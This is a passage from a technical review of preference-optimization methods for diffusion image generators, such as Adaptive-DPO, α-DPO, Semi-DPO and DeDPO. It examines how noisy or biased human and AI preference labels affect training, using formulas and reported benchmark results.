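| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 20.82 / 26.26 | 21.19 / 26.37 | 21.64 / 26.95 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 22.23 / 26.85 | 22.73 / 27.32 | 22.76 / 27.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPDv2 | 20.82 / 26.11 | 20.91 / 26.46 | 20.90 / 27.03 |
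| Stable Diffusion XL, HPDv2 | 22.28 / 26.85 | 22.32 / 26.98 | 22.24 / 27.26 |

On HPDv2, FiFA used HPSv2 to choose the training pairs, and it improved on full-dataset training in HPSv2 but not in PickScore. One would expect this when the same metric selects the training data and scores the results. The Pick-a-Pic results are better evidence, because FiFA used PickScore to choose those pairs and HPSv2 rose as well. Human raters also compared the two versions of Stable Diffusion XL trained on Pick-a-Pic, on 400 prompts with three raters each. They preferred FiFA's version 54.8% of the time and the version trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time.

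Yang and colleagues report 18 GPU hours for training Stable Diffusion XL with FiFA and 1,760 with all pairs. They did not hold everything else constant, though. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA's run used a learning rate ten times higher and much smaller batches, and the Stable Diffusion XL model they compared against was a checkpoint released by others. A random subset did worse than FiFA's, so the choice of pairs matters, but some of FiFA's lead over full training may come from differences in settings.

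Rating the prompts also reduced harmful output. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic made the generator produce more sexual or otherwise harmful images for neutral prompts such as "a woman standing", while the version trained with FiFA produced fewer than the original model. The Pick-a-Pic labels were presumably right about what the users preferred, so correcting label errors would not have solved this problem.

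### A flip rate for each pair

An appendix to the FiFA paper contains an early attempt to account for label noise in the loss. Yang and colleagues modified conservative DPO, which assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset, by giving each pair its own rate, computed from PickScore. If $r^w$ and $r^l$ are the scores of the recorded winner and loser in PickScore's usual units, the assumed chance of a flip is $\sigma(r^l-r^w)$, and the target for the recorded winner is $1-\sigma(r^l-r^w)=\sigma(r^w-r^l)$.

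With this change, the generator learns from PickScore alone, because reversing the human label swaps the two scores but leaves each image's target the same. The loss therefore trains on AI labels. It improves on the pipelines that relabelled pairs with reward models by giving near-ties a target near one half instead of 0 or 1. FiFA's selection still helped under this loss.

*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) later built a full method on a similar idea. It replaces the binary label with a smoothed distribution from a reward model, on the grounds that preferences vary between people. Its loss approaches zero when the two images are about equally good. Soft targets make a labeller less overconfident on close pairs, but they don't help when the labeller is confident and wrong.

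### Flipping labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues took up the problem in March 2025 with a method called Adaptive-DPO. They first measured how much damage wrong labels do, by reversing a random share of the labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 and training with plain Diffusion-DPO. Before training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of −0.15 and Stable Diffusion XL 0.51. "Gain kept" is the improvement over those starting points, as a share of the improvement without added flips:

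| Labels flipped | SD 1.5, ImageReward | Gain kept | SDXL, ImageReward | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% |

Even with 30% of labels flipped, both generators are better than before training. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome a "total deterioration" and stress that the score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns negative, but zero has no special meaning on ImageReward's scale.

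The losses are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. At the start of training every label has equal weight, so flipping a random share $f$ of them shrinks the average training update to $1-2f$ of its former size: 80%, 60% and 40% for the three flip rates. Stable Diffusion XL's results are close to these figures, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's are somewhat worse. Wrong labels already in the data do not change the prediction, because they shrink the update by the same factor with and without the added flips. They do affect the total share of wrong labels, since flipping a wrong label makes it right. If a tenth of the labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 30% at random would bring that share to 34%.

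### How Adaptive-DPO judges a pair

Adaptive-DPO needs no flip rate and no outside reward model. It uses the generator's own predictions to decide which labels to distrust, on the premise that a network learns the pattern in the majority of labels before it fits the exceptions. That premise comes from research on image classifiers. For each pair in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes $\ell$, the generator's logit in favour of the recorded winner before multiplication by $\beta$. It does this with $M$ versions of the generator: the current one and running averages of its earlier parameters.
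2. It averages the versions' disagreement with the label, $c = 1-\frac1M\sum_m\sigma(15\,\ell_m)$. This is near 1 when they all think that the other image won.
3. It computes the variance $s$ of $\ell$ across the versions, which is large when the generator keeps changing its verdict.
4. It multiplies the two to get a suspicion score, $u = s\,c$.
5. It turns $u$ into a weight $W$ and a margin $\Gamma$, and trains on the loss below.

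$$L=-W\log\sigma(\beta\ell-\Gamma),\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+k_1u},\qquad \Gamma=k_2u^2+c_2$$

With $k_1=10$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with $u=0$ has full weight, one with $u=0.1$ has half, and one with $u=0.5$ has a sixth. The constant $k_2$ is negative, so trusted pairs get the largest margin. The value of $c_2$ follows the average logit of the batch. The pull of a label is now $W\,\sigma(\Gamma-\beta\ell)$. For a trusted pair with a logit of 2, the pull is 0.12 under plain DPO and 0.50 with a margin of 2, so the margin keeps the generator learning from pairs it already orders correctly.

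Zhang and colleagues call $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability". These names are confusing because neither quantity involves annotators, and because a large $c$ means low confidence in the label and a large $s$ means low stability. Zhang and colleagues intend $c$ to catch plain mistakes, where the generator's preference strongly disagrees with the label, and $s$ to catch matters of taste, where that preference fluctuates.

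Multiplying the two weakens this design. If every version of the generator disagrees with a label by exactly the same amount, the variance is zero, so $u$ is zero and the pair gets full weight and the largest margin. This is probably uncommon while the generator is still learning, because its logit on an easy pair keeps changing and earlier versions lag behind. But late in training, when the versions agree, the algorithm could assign a lower $u$ to an obviously wrong label. To check the score, the team flipped 20% of the labels and sorted pairs by $u$. The share of flipped labels increased with $u$.

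### Results with flipped and unaltered labels

With added flips, Adaptive-DPO holds up far better than either alternative. These are again ImageReward figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, on the same prompts as before:

| Labels flipped | Robust DPO | Gain kept | Adaptive-DPO | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.39 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 51% | 0.34 | 84% |
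| 30% | −0.02 | 37% | 0.31 | 79% |

Adaptive-DPO with 30% of labels flipped beats plain DPO with none flipped, 0.31 to 0.16. Part of that lead reflects Adaptive-DPO's much better results on unaltered data, so a clearer measure of robustness to noise is the share of its gain that each method keeps when labels are flipped. At 30% flips, Adaptive-DPO keeps 66% to 79% of its gain across the three prompt sets tested, while plain DPO keeps less than a third on each.

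Robust DPO's poor results are surprising, given its success with film reviews. Part of the reason may be that training doesn't move the logits far from zero. When the logit is zero, robust DPO multiplies the gradient from every label, right or wrong, by $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate it assumes. This is the same as raising the learning rate, and Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales gradients to a standard size, would mostly cancel it. Robust DPO starts to differ from plain DPO only once the logits are well away from zero.

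On unaltered labels, Zhang and colleagues compared more methods:

| Training on Pick-a-Pic v2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training on the winning images only | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion-DPO on majority-vote labels | 0.32 | not tested |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

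The large lead on Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost disappears on Stable Diffusion XL, where robust DPO is 0.02 behind on ImageReward and 0.01 ahead on HPS, a predecessor of HPSv2. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, robust DPO has a higher ImageReward than plain DPO for both generators on all three sets of prompts, which contradicts their statement that it brings no improvement on real image data. The gains are small on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a correction that assumes random flips seems to have some use on real human labels.

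Another result suggests that detecting bad labels does not explain the whole gain. The team tried four formulas for the weight. All of them fall as $u$ rises, so they rank the pairs by suspicion in the same order, but ImageReward ranged from 0.43 with the chosen formula to 0.07 with a sigmoid, which is worse than plain DPO. How steeply the weight falls therefore matters at least as much as which pairs look suspicious. One of the other formulas reached only 0.37 on ImageReward but beat the chosen one on HPS and on the LAION aesthetic score. Removing the margin lowers ImageReward only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41. The method also improves IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, raising ImageReward from 0.16 to 0.33.

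### A vote in which the human is outnumbered

The majority-vote experiment deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it is in effect a test of AI labels. Zhang and colleagues labeled every pair with each of four models (PickScore, ImageReward, the LAION aesthetic predictor and HPS), added the original human label as a fifth vote, and trained plain Diffusion-DPO on the majority label. The human label decides the outcome only when the models split two against two. Otherwise, at least three models agree, and their choice becomes the label even if the human chose differently.

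Training on the voted labels doubled ImageReward from 0.16 to 0.32. But the four models that voted also supplied the four reported metrics, so the voted labels train the generator to score well on its own evaluation. Adaptive-DPO beat the vote on nearly every score without using any of those models in training, which is the most convincing result in the paper. It was only slightly faster than the vote. On eight V100 graphics cards, plain DPO took about 25 hours, Adaptive-DPO 32, and the vote 35 including relabelling. The team did not train Adaptive-DPO on the voted labels, which would have shown how it performs when labels come mostly from models.

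### Is noise in image labels a different kind of noise?

Zhang and colleagues justify a new method for images partly by contrasting images with text. They argue that people judge text by relatively simple criteria, such as length or accuracy, so noisy text labels are mainly mistakes, and a measure of the model's confidence is enough to find them. With images, people also disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues believe confidence alone can't detect the image pairs that cause such disagreement, so they added the variance term.

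The part of this argument about images is sound. It fits the team's own poll on the two fantasy illustrations, which split 18 to 7. Later work on images also holds that label noise involves more than mistakes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, blame compressing several qualities into one label, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *α-DPO*, distinguish mislabelled pairs from individual preferences.

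The half that concerns text is wrong, or at least far too strong. Five months before Adaptive-DPO, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, a different team, had examined two datasets of answers from language models in which several people judged each pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after the team set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The team then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

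| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The most common reason for disagreement is length, one of the two supposedly simple criteria. The last row is the closest to annotator mistakes, but it also includes people who noticed the same error and cared about it to different degrees. The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Even a generous correction for this would not make annotator mistakes the cause of most of these disagreements.

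The two fields therefore differ at most in degree. Some text has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a line of code, and a label that favours the wrong answer is an error. Some image prompts can be checked too, such as a request for five apples. It is unclear whether contested pairs are more common for images, because the available agreement rates come from datasets with different prompts, instructions and ways of counting ties. The theory of robust DPO and related methods assumes that labels are flipped at random, and disagreement about taste violates that assumption for text as much as for images.

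### What happens to the minority's taste

Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to a minority label whether it is a mistake or a sincere preference. Suppose all 25 people in the poll had contributed a label for the pair of illustrations. Plain DPO would pull the generator towards a probability of 0.72 for the popular image, which is the share of people who prefer it. Halving the weight of the seven dissenting labels would raise that probability to 0.84. Cutting their weight to a sixth would raise it to 0.94, and the generator would behave as if people nearly agreed.

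This may be acceptable for a developer who wants one generator that pleases as many people as possible, and Zhang and colleagues state that they want labels consistent with the general public. It is a drawback for everyone else. The team designed separate terms for mistakes and for taste, but the product $u$ merges them, so the loss can't discard mistakes and keep differences in taste. FiFA has a milder version of the same problem. It drops low-margin pairs, which often differ only in style, and so removes both sides of the disagreement.

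Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained text reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote, and had the models predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. These models were better than standard ones at telling which pairs people disagree on. The method needs several labels per pair, which Pick-a-Pic seldom provides.

### When the majority pattern is the error

So far, every label-flipping experiment on images has reversed human labels at random. Random flips are nearly ideal for Adaptive-DPO because the network can't predict them from the images, so it learns the true preference first and the flipped labels stand out. If an AI labeller consistently favours certain image features, the network can learn that pattern too, and the wrong labels may be harder to detect.

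Adaptive-DPO amplifies whichever preference is more common among similar pairs. In the earlier example of 300 photo-illustration pairs, the labeller wrongly chose the illustration in 170. Once the generator has learned that illustrations are usually preferred, the 130 correct labels look suspicious. If the algorithm halves their weight, the wrong labels' share of the total weight rises from 57% to 72%. If only 90 of the 300 labels were wrong, halving the weight of those 90 would cut their share from 30% to 18%.

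When a labeller's mistakes are scattered and hard to predict, correct labels elsewhere in the dataset can compensate for them. If the labeller is right on 83% of all pairs, the generator could learn a general preference for realism from other pairs and apply it to the photographs. This probably fails when the mistakes are easy to predict, as Dr. DPO did on text with only 20% of labels flipped according to answer length. A biased labeller can mislead the generator even if most of its labels are right, as long as a simple feature, such as length or style, predicts which ones are wrong.

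Mixing in human labels would not necessarily help. If one photo-illustration pair in four had a correct human label and the AI labeller chose the illustration in all the others, the AI labels would outnumber the human ones three to one. The algorithm has no input that records where a label came from, so it would tend to treat the human labels as suspect.

FiFA's filter could also make matters worse when one reward model both labels the pairs and computes the margins. The filter then keeps the pairs with the largest margins, including any whose margins are large because the model is strongly biased. A filter could catch some of these errors if it kept the sign of the margin and used a reward model trained on human choices to check labels from a vision-language model, provided the two models do not share the errors.

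Pham and colleagues similarly object that most existing robust methods target random or worst-case errors, not errors in a particular direction. Their method, DeDPO, does keep track of which labels are human.

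## Two 2026 methods for mislabelled and conflicting image pairs

Adaptive-DPO kept the DPO loss and changed how much each pair counts, whereas α-DPO, by Li, Yang and colleagues, replaces the loss. They argue that Diffusion-DPO makes the generator spread its probability over everything the labels favour, including what only the wrong labels favour. Their loss concentrates on the main preference instead. An unrelated method for language models, which appeared as *α-DPO* in 2024 and as *AlphaDPO* in 2025, has the same short name. It adjusts the reference model to give each pair its own reward margin.

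### Covering every mode or keeping the largest

The argument rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $p$ be the ideal distribution of images that the labels imply and $q$ the generator's distribution. The forward and reverse divergences are

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

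The forward divergence averages over the ideal distribution, so it is large when the generator almost never produces something that the labels favour. The reverse divergence averages over the generator's output, so it is large when the generator often produces something that the labels rarely favour. Leaving out a small part of the ideal distribution increases the reverse divergence only slightly.

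Suppose people want photographs for some prompt, but wrong labels have left an ideal distribution with 18% illustrations. Suppose also that the generator is too limited to match this distribution exactly. It can produce both styles, at the price of many unconvincing mixtures, or it can keep to photographs:

| | Photographs | Mixtures | Illustrations | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
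| Ideal, according to the labels | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad generator | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Narrow generator | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Forward KL favours the broad generator, while reverse KL favours the narrow one, which drops the mislabelled mode. However, a generator flexible enough to match the ideal distribution would reproduce the illustrations under either divergence. Reverse KL also favours dropping the smaller mode, whether or not it is the mislabelled one. If a biased labeller had produced 80% illustrations and 18% photographs, the narrow generator would drop the photographs.

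### Does Diffusion-DPO use forward or reverse KL?

*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through F-Divergence Minimization* describes existing preference methods for image generators as relying solely on reverse KL. This description and the argument for α-DPO concern different pairs of distributions, so the contradiction between them is only apparent. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out both in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*.

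The reverse KL is the penalty for leaving the reference model. The reinforcement learning problem behind DPO is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(c,x)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

and this penalty determines the ideal generator $p^*$. The forward KL describes how DPO then fits the generator to that ideal. For a single pair, the label is a tiny distribution, $(z,1-z)$, and the generator's verdict is another, $(\sigma(a),1-\sigma(a))$. The cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL from the first to the second plus a constant that training cannot change. Li, Xu and colleagues prove a broader version for whole denoising paths, with many samples per prompt instead of two. Their proof assumes that the reference model produced the samples, which is untrue of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on Pick-a-Pic.

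Reinforcement learning on the original problem instead minimises the reverse KL to the ideal, because the expression it maximises, given above, equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$ up to a constant. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore have the same ideal but approximate it differently when the generator cannot reach it.

Every classifier trained with cross-entropy minimises a forward KL in this sense, so the finding isn't specific to diffusion models. It is another way of explaining why DPO is strongly affected by labels that contradict the model's predictions.

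### DMPO: the same pairs with reverse KL

The method of Li, Xu and colleagues, DMPO, swaps the two distributions in the loss. A hard label would make the reverse KL infinite, because the generator always gives the losing image some probability. DMPO therefore sets the target for the recorded winner at $z=0.99$ for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL. With $a$ as the logit in favour of that winner, the loss is

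$$L_{\text{DMPO}}=\sigma(a)\log\frac{\sigma(a)}{z}+(1-\sigma(a))\log\frac{1-\sigma(a)}{1-z}$$

Its pull on the logit $a$ has strength $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))\,(4.6-a)$, where 4.6 is the logit of 0.99. The first two factors shrink as the generator becomes more confident in either image. When the generator favours the better image with a logit of 2, a flipped label pulls 2.5 times as hard as a correct one, compared with 7.4 times under plain DPO.

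The formula also shows what mode-seeking means for a group of similar pairs that share one logit. The table gives the probability of the better image at which the pulls of correct and wrong labels balance:

| Labels that name the better image | Plain DPO settles at | DMPO settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 43% | 0.43 | 0.35 |

DMPO exaggerates the majority preference in the labels, which undoes some of the damage from random flips. In the last row, which repeats the earlier case of a biased labeller that gets 170 of 300 photo-illustration pairs wrong, DMPO strengthens the error because most of the labels are wrong.

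A demonstration by Li, Xu and colleagues shows how DMPO can neglect minority tastes. They trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane, with preferred points in two clusters of unequal size and undesirable points elsewhere. DPO spread its samples fairly evenly outside the undesirable region. DMPO concentrated its samples on the larger cluster, which they present as the more accurate result. But the smaller cluster held 40% of the preferred points, and none of them was a mistake. Wang (2025) notes in *APO*, a paper on language models, that reverse KL risks mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of outputs.

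On real images, the benefit shrinks as the starting generator improves. These are ImageReward scores on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, after training on its original labels:

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Winning images only | 0.50 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.08 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| DMPO | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.25 |

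DMPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO falls from 0.47 to 0.10 to 0.02. On the oldest generator, ordinary training on the winning images alone achieves most of the gain, so much of that lead may not come from the direction of the divergence. Li, Xu and colleagues did not flip any labels, so the robustness to noise that the loss suggests remains untested.

### α-DPO and its changing α

α-DPO uses a family of divergences that runs from one KL to the other:

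$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1-\sum_x p(x)^{1-\alpha}\,q(x)^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The divergence becomes the forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, the broad generator in the first table scores 0.30 and the narrow one 0.23, so minimising the divergence already favours dropping the illustrations.

The method sets $\alpha$ separately for each pair and updates it during training. If $P$ is the generator's current probability for the recorded label, then $\alpha=\mu P$, where $\mu$ is a constant. An online summary of the α-DPO paper explains that a label the generator finds implausible is probably wrong and so gets a small $\alpha$, which is supposed to make the loss more mode-seeking. By the formula, however, a small $\alpha$ makes it less so. The loss for one pair in the same summary is

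$$\frac{P^\alpha-\alpha P-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

For a label that the generator contradicts with a logit of −2, this loss gives a gradient weight of 0.67 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, compared with 0.88 under plain DPO. The schedule gives such labels the small $\alpha$ and therefore the weaker protection. Either the summary misstates the formula or the explanation of the schedule is backwards. The team's released code should show which is wrong.

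Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in Pick-a-Pic v2. They compared it with the two standard corrections and with Hölder-DPO, a language-model method from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) that also detects mislabelled pairs. The results are for Stable Diffusion XL, and each column should be read only from top to bottom:

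| Training | 20% flipped, ImageReward | 20% flipped, HPSv2 | Original labels, ImageReward | Original labels, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 28.20 | – | – |
| Plain DPO | 0.91 | 29.12 | 0.97 | 29.77 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.86 | 28.83 | 1.01 | 30.12 |
| Robust DPO | 0.85 | 28.77 | 1.03 | 30.38 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.92 | 29.12 | 1.03 | 29.97 |
| α-DPO | 1.00 | 30.38 | 1.05 | 30.86 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, α-DPO raises the ImageReward score by 0.28 over the starting model, about 1.5 times plain DPO's gain. With 40% flipped, its images beat the starting model's on 70.6% of prompts when scored by HPSv2 and 62.0% when scored by ImageReward, while most of the other methods fall below 50%.

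Surprisingly, Robust DPO loses to plain DPO when a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the situation it was designed for, but beats it on the original labels. Differences in settings, such as the effective learning rate, could partly explain these results and could also contribute to α-DPO's lead.

On the original labels, that lead is small and depends on the schedule. With a constant $\alpha$, the ImageReward score is at most 1.019, slightly below robust DPO's 1.030. The schedule seems to help, whatever the reason. The summary also describes α-DPO as the first noise-robust version of DPO made for image generation, but Adaptive-DPO came earlier.

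### Semi-DPO: pairs on which the qualities conflict

Semi-DPO, by Liu, Li and colleagues, treats a preference label as noisy when each image is better than the other in some respect. If the winner has better composition but poorer texture, training on the label also pushes the generator towards the poorer texture.

They support this with a theorem about single-pair gradients. Take one quality, such as composition, and let $p_a$ be the share of pairs in which the preferred image is also better on that quality, and $p_c$ the share in which it is worse. If $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the average strengths with which the two groups push the generator towards and away from better composition, the variance of that push is at least

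$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

If 30% of pairs conflict and every push has strength 1, the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the variance is at least 0.84, a standard deviation of about 0.92. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that training oscillates and settles on a poor solution. But training averages over large batches, and over 1,000 pairs the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, far below the average push. The greater harm is probably the drop in the average push from 1 to 0.4, which 30% random flips would also cause.

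Such a label is not necessarily wrong, either. When a person chooses the image with better composition despite its poorer texture, the choice shows how they weigh the two, which labels on pairs without a conflict cannot show. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* describes a common workaround, generating images until one is better in every respect, but argues that this leaves the conflict in the DPO loss unresolved.

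Semi-DPO looks for such one-sided pairs in the existing data. It scores both images of every pair with PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A pair counts as clean only if all five give the higher score to the image the person preferred. In Pick-a-Pic v2, 176,999 pairs pass, or 21% of those without a tie. Semi-DPO sets aside 3,992 of these for validation and trains a first model on the rest with plain Diffusion-DPO.

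It then discards the human labels on the other 79% and has the model relabel those pairs. The sign of the model's logit decides the winner, and the size of the logit measures confidence. Because the logit depends on the timestep, one pair can get different labels at different timesteps. When the images are nearly all noise, the model can compare only their overall layout, but at small $t$ it can also compare details such as texture. In principle, each image can then win at the timesteps where the features it does better are visible.

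The loss in each round adds the relabelled pairs to the clean ones:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other pairs},\,t}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(|a_{\text{prev}}|>\tau_j\big)\cdot\big(-\log\sigma(\hat a)\big)\Big]$$

- $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the Diffusion-DPO loss on the clean pairs.
- $a_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous round's logit for the pair at timestep $t$.
- $\tau_j$ is the confidence threshold for the interval of timesteps that contains $t$. The algorithm updates it every round, because the labels are more accurate at some timesteps than at others.
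- $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the previous model was confident enough and 0 otherwise, so unsure labels have no effect.
- $\hat a$ is the current model's logit in favour of the image that the previous model chose.

A model that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, and the clean pairs are there to limit this.

### What the rounds of relabelling gain

Liu, Li and colleagues report these scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPDv2 test prompts. Diffusion-KTO, another preference method, judges images singly instead of in pairs:

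| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 20.86 | 12.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.339 | 21.31 | 12.74 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.690 | 21.45 | 13.02 |
| Semi-DPO, clean pairs only | 0.569 | 21.49 | 13.04 |
| Semi-DPO, one round of relabelling | 0.798 | 21.89 | 13.50 |
| Semi-DPO, two rounds | 0.816 | 21.95 | 13.51 |

Training on the clean fifth of the data works better than training on all of it, and the first round of relabelling adds a further gain of about the same size. The second round adds little, so the team stopped after two. MPS deserves the most weight because it is the only one of these metrics that was not used to select the clean pairs. Semi-DPO raises MPS by 1.30, compared with 0.53 for Diffusion-DPO.

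Adding scorers also improved the first model. In a separate test, expanding the committee from just CLIP and the aesthetic predictor to all five scorers raised the model's ImageReward from 0.417 to 0.563 and its MPS from 10.40 to 10.55. The model improved despite having less training data, since a stricter committee passes fewer pairs.

Semi-DPO's results are less favourable on tests of whether images contain what the prompt requested. On GenEval, which covers objects, counts, colours and positions, Semi-DPO raises Stable Diffusion 1.5's score to 47.3, compared with 43.0 for Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion XL the two nearly tie, at 58.4 and 58.0. On T2I-CompBench++, another such benchmark, Liu, Li and colleagues find that Diffusion-DPO leads on Stable Diffusion XL for colour (0.694 to 0.662), shape, texture and two-dimensional positions, while Semi-DPO leads for depth, number and complex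 prompts. Higher preference scores on Stable Diffusion XL therefore did not bring consistently better prompt-following.

### When the scorers share a bias

Semi-DPO needs no new human labels and no reward model in its loss, but it uses five AI scorers to decide which human labels to keep. As with RankDPO's vote, agreement is weaker evidence when the scorers are related. PickScore and HPSv2 were both built from CLIP, which is also one of the five scorers.

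The 21% pass rate suggests that the scorers tend to agree with people on the same pairs. Wu, Huang and Wei reported accuracies for CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic's test set. At those accuracies, if errors were independent, all four would match the human label on 18% of pairs, and adding the fifth scorer could only lower that figure. Some pairs are easy for every scorer, which would produce this overlap even without a shared bias. PickScore had also seen some of the pairs in training.

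A bias shared by all the scorers could overturn even a clear human majority. Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs of a photograph and an illustration, people chose the photograph in 240 of them, and all five scorers always favour the illustration. A pair enters the clean set only if the scorers agree with the human label, so only the 60 pairs in which people chose the illustration get in. The first model is therefore trained on no pairs in which the photograph wins, and it will probably relabel many of the other 240 in favour of the illustration. The clean set then reinforces that preference in every later round.

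Semi-DPO therefore uses AI labels to clean human ones. It suits scattered human mistakes that the scorers can detect, but it does not protect against biases that the scorers share and people do not.

### SmPO-Diffusion: weighting pairs by the size of the difference

SmPO-Diffusion, the method of *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, also relies on a scorer but doesn't sort pairs into clean and noisy. PickScore chooses the winner of every pair and supplies a degree of preference. Let $d$ be the difference between the two scores, after rescaling so that the highest and lowest scores in the dataset are one apart. The soft label is $\sigma(d)$, and the loss is

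$$L_{\text{SmPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(10\,(2\sigma(d)-1)\,a\big)$$

where $a$ is the logit in favour of PickScore's winner. The multiplier on the logit is 0 for a tie, about 1 when $d$ is 0.2, and 2.4 when $d$ is 0.5. The gradient therefore vanishes on ties, although the loss itself stays at $\log 2$ and does not approach zero as the paper states.

An ordinary soft target of 0.55 would stop pulling once the generator's implied probability reached 0.55, but for a pair with the same soft label, SmPO-Diffusion applies almost exactly the plain DPO loss and keeps pulling towards 1. Its soft labels thus act as weights on hard labels. If PickScore has a strong bias, the biased pairs have large score differences and get the largest multipliers.

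The method's results are good, but smoothing contributes only a small part of them. The other part of the method replaces the random Gaussian noise that Diffusion-DPO adds to each image. It runs the denoising process backwards for up to nine steps, plus one corrective step, to estimate the noisy image that the model itself would have started from. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPDv2 prompts, ImageReward rose as follows:

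| Method | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.195 | 21.29 |
| With backward denoising | 0.761 | 21.72 |
| With the corrective step | 0.778 | 21.87 |
| With smoothed labels | 0.885 | 22.08 |

Smoothing accounts for about a sixth of the total gain in ImageReward and a quarter of the gain in PickScore. Even these shares may overstate its effect, because the last step apparently also replaces the human labels with PickScore's choices. The paper treats those choices as a cleaned version of Pick-a-Pic's labels, though they still reflect the tastes that Pick-a-Pic's users share.

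## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels, 2026

A flip correction can handle systematic errors if the developer knows the AI labeller's error rate on each kind of pair. Pham and colleagues' method, DeDPO (debiased DPO), needs neither these rates nor a list of the kinds of pair. The developer has an AI model label every pair, has people label a random subset as well, and uses the disagreements on that subset to correct the training signal from the whole dataset. The method makes no assumptions about how the AI labeller goes wrong, but it relies heavily on assumptions about how the developer chose the subset.

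### Human labels as missing data

The idea comes from the statistics of missing data. Every pair could have a human label, but most don't. One remedy is to fill in each missing label with a prediction, in this case the AI label. Another is to use only the pairs with human labels and weight each by the inverse of its chance of being chosen for human labeling, so that a pair with a one in four chance counts for itself and three others. Causal inference faces the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if they had not taken it.

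DeDPO combines the two remedies in a doubly robust estimator, which is unbiased if either the AI labels or the probabilities of human labeling are correct. The developer knows these probabilities because they choose at random which pairs humans label. The AI labels therefore don't bias the result, however inaccurate they are, although they can make it noisier.

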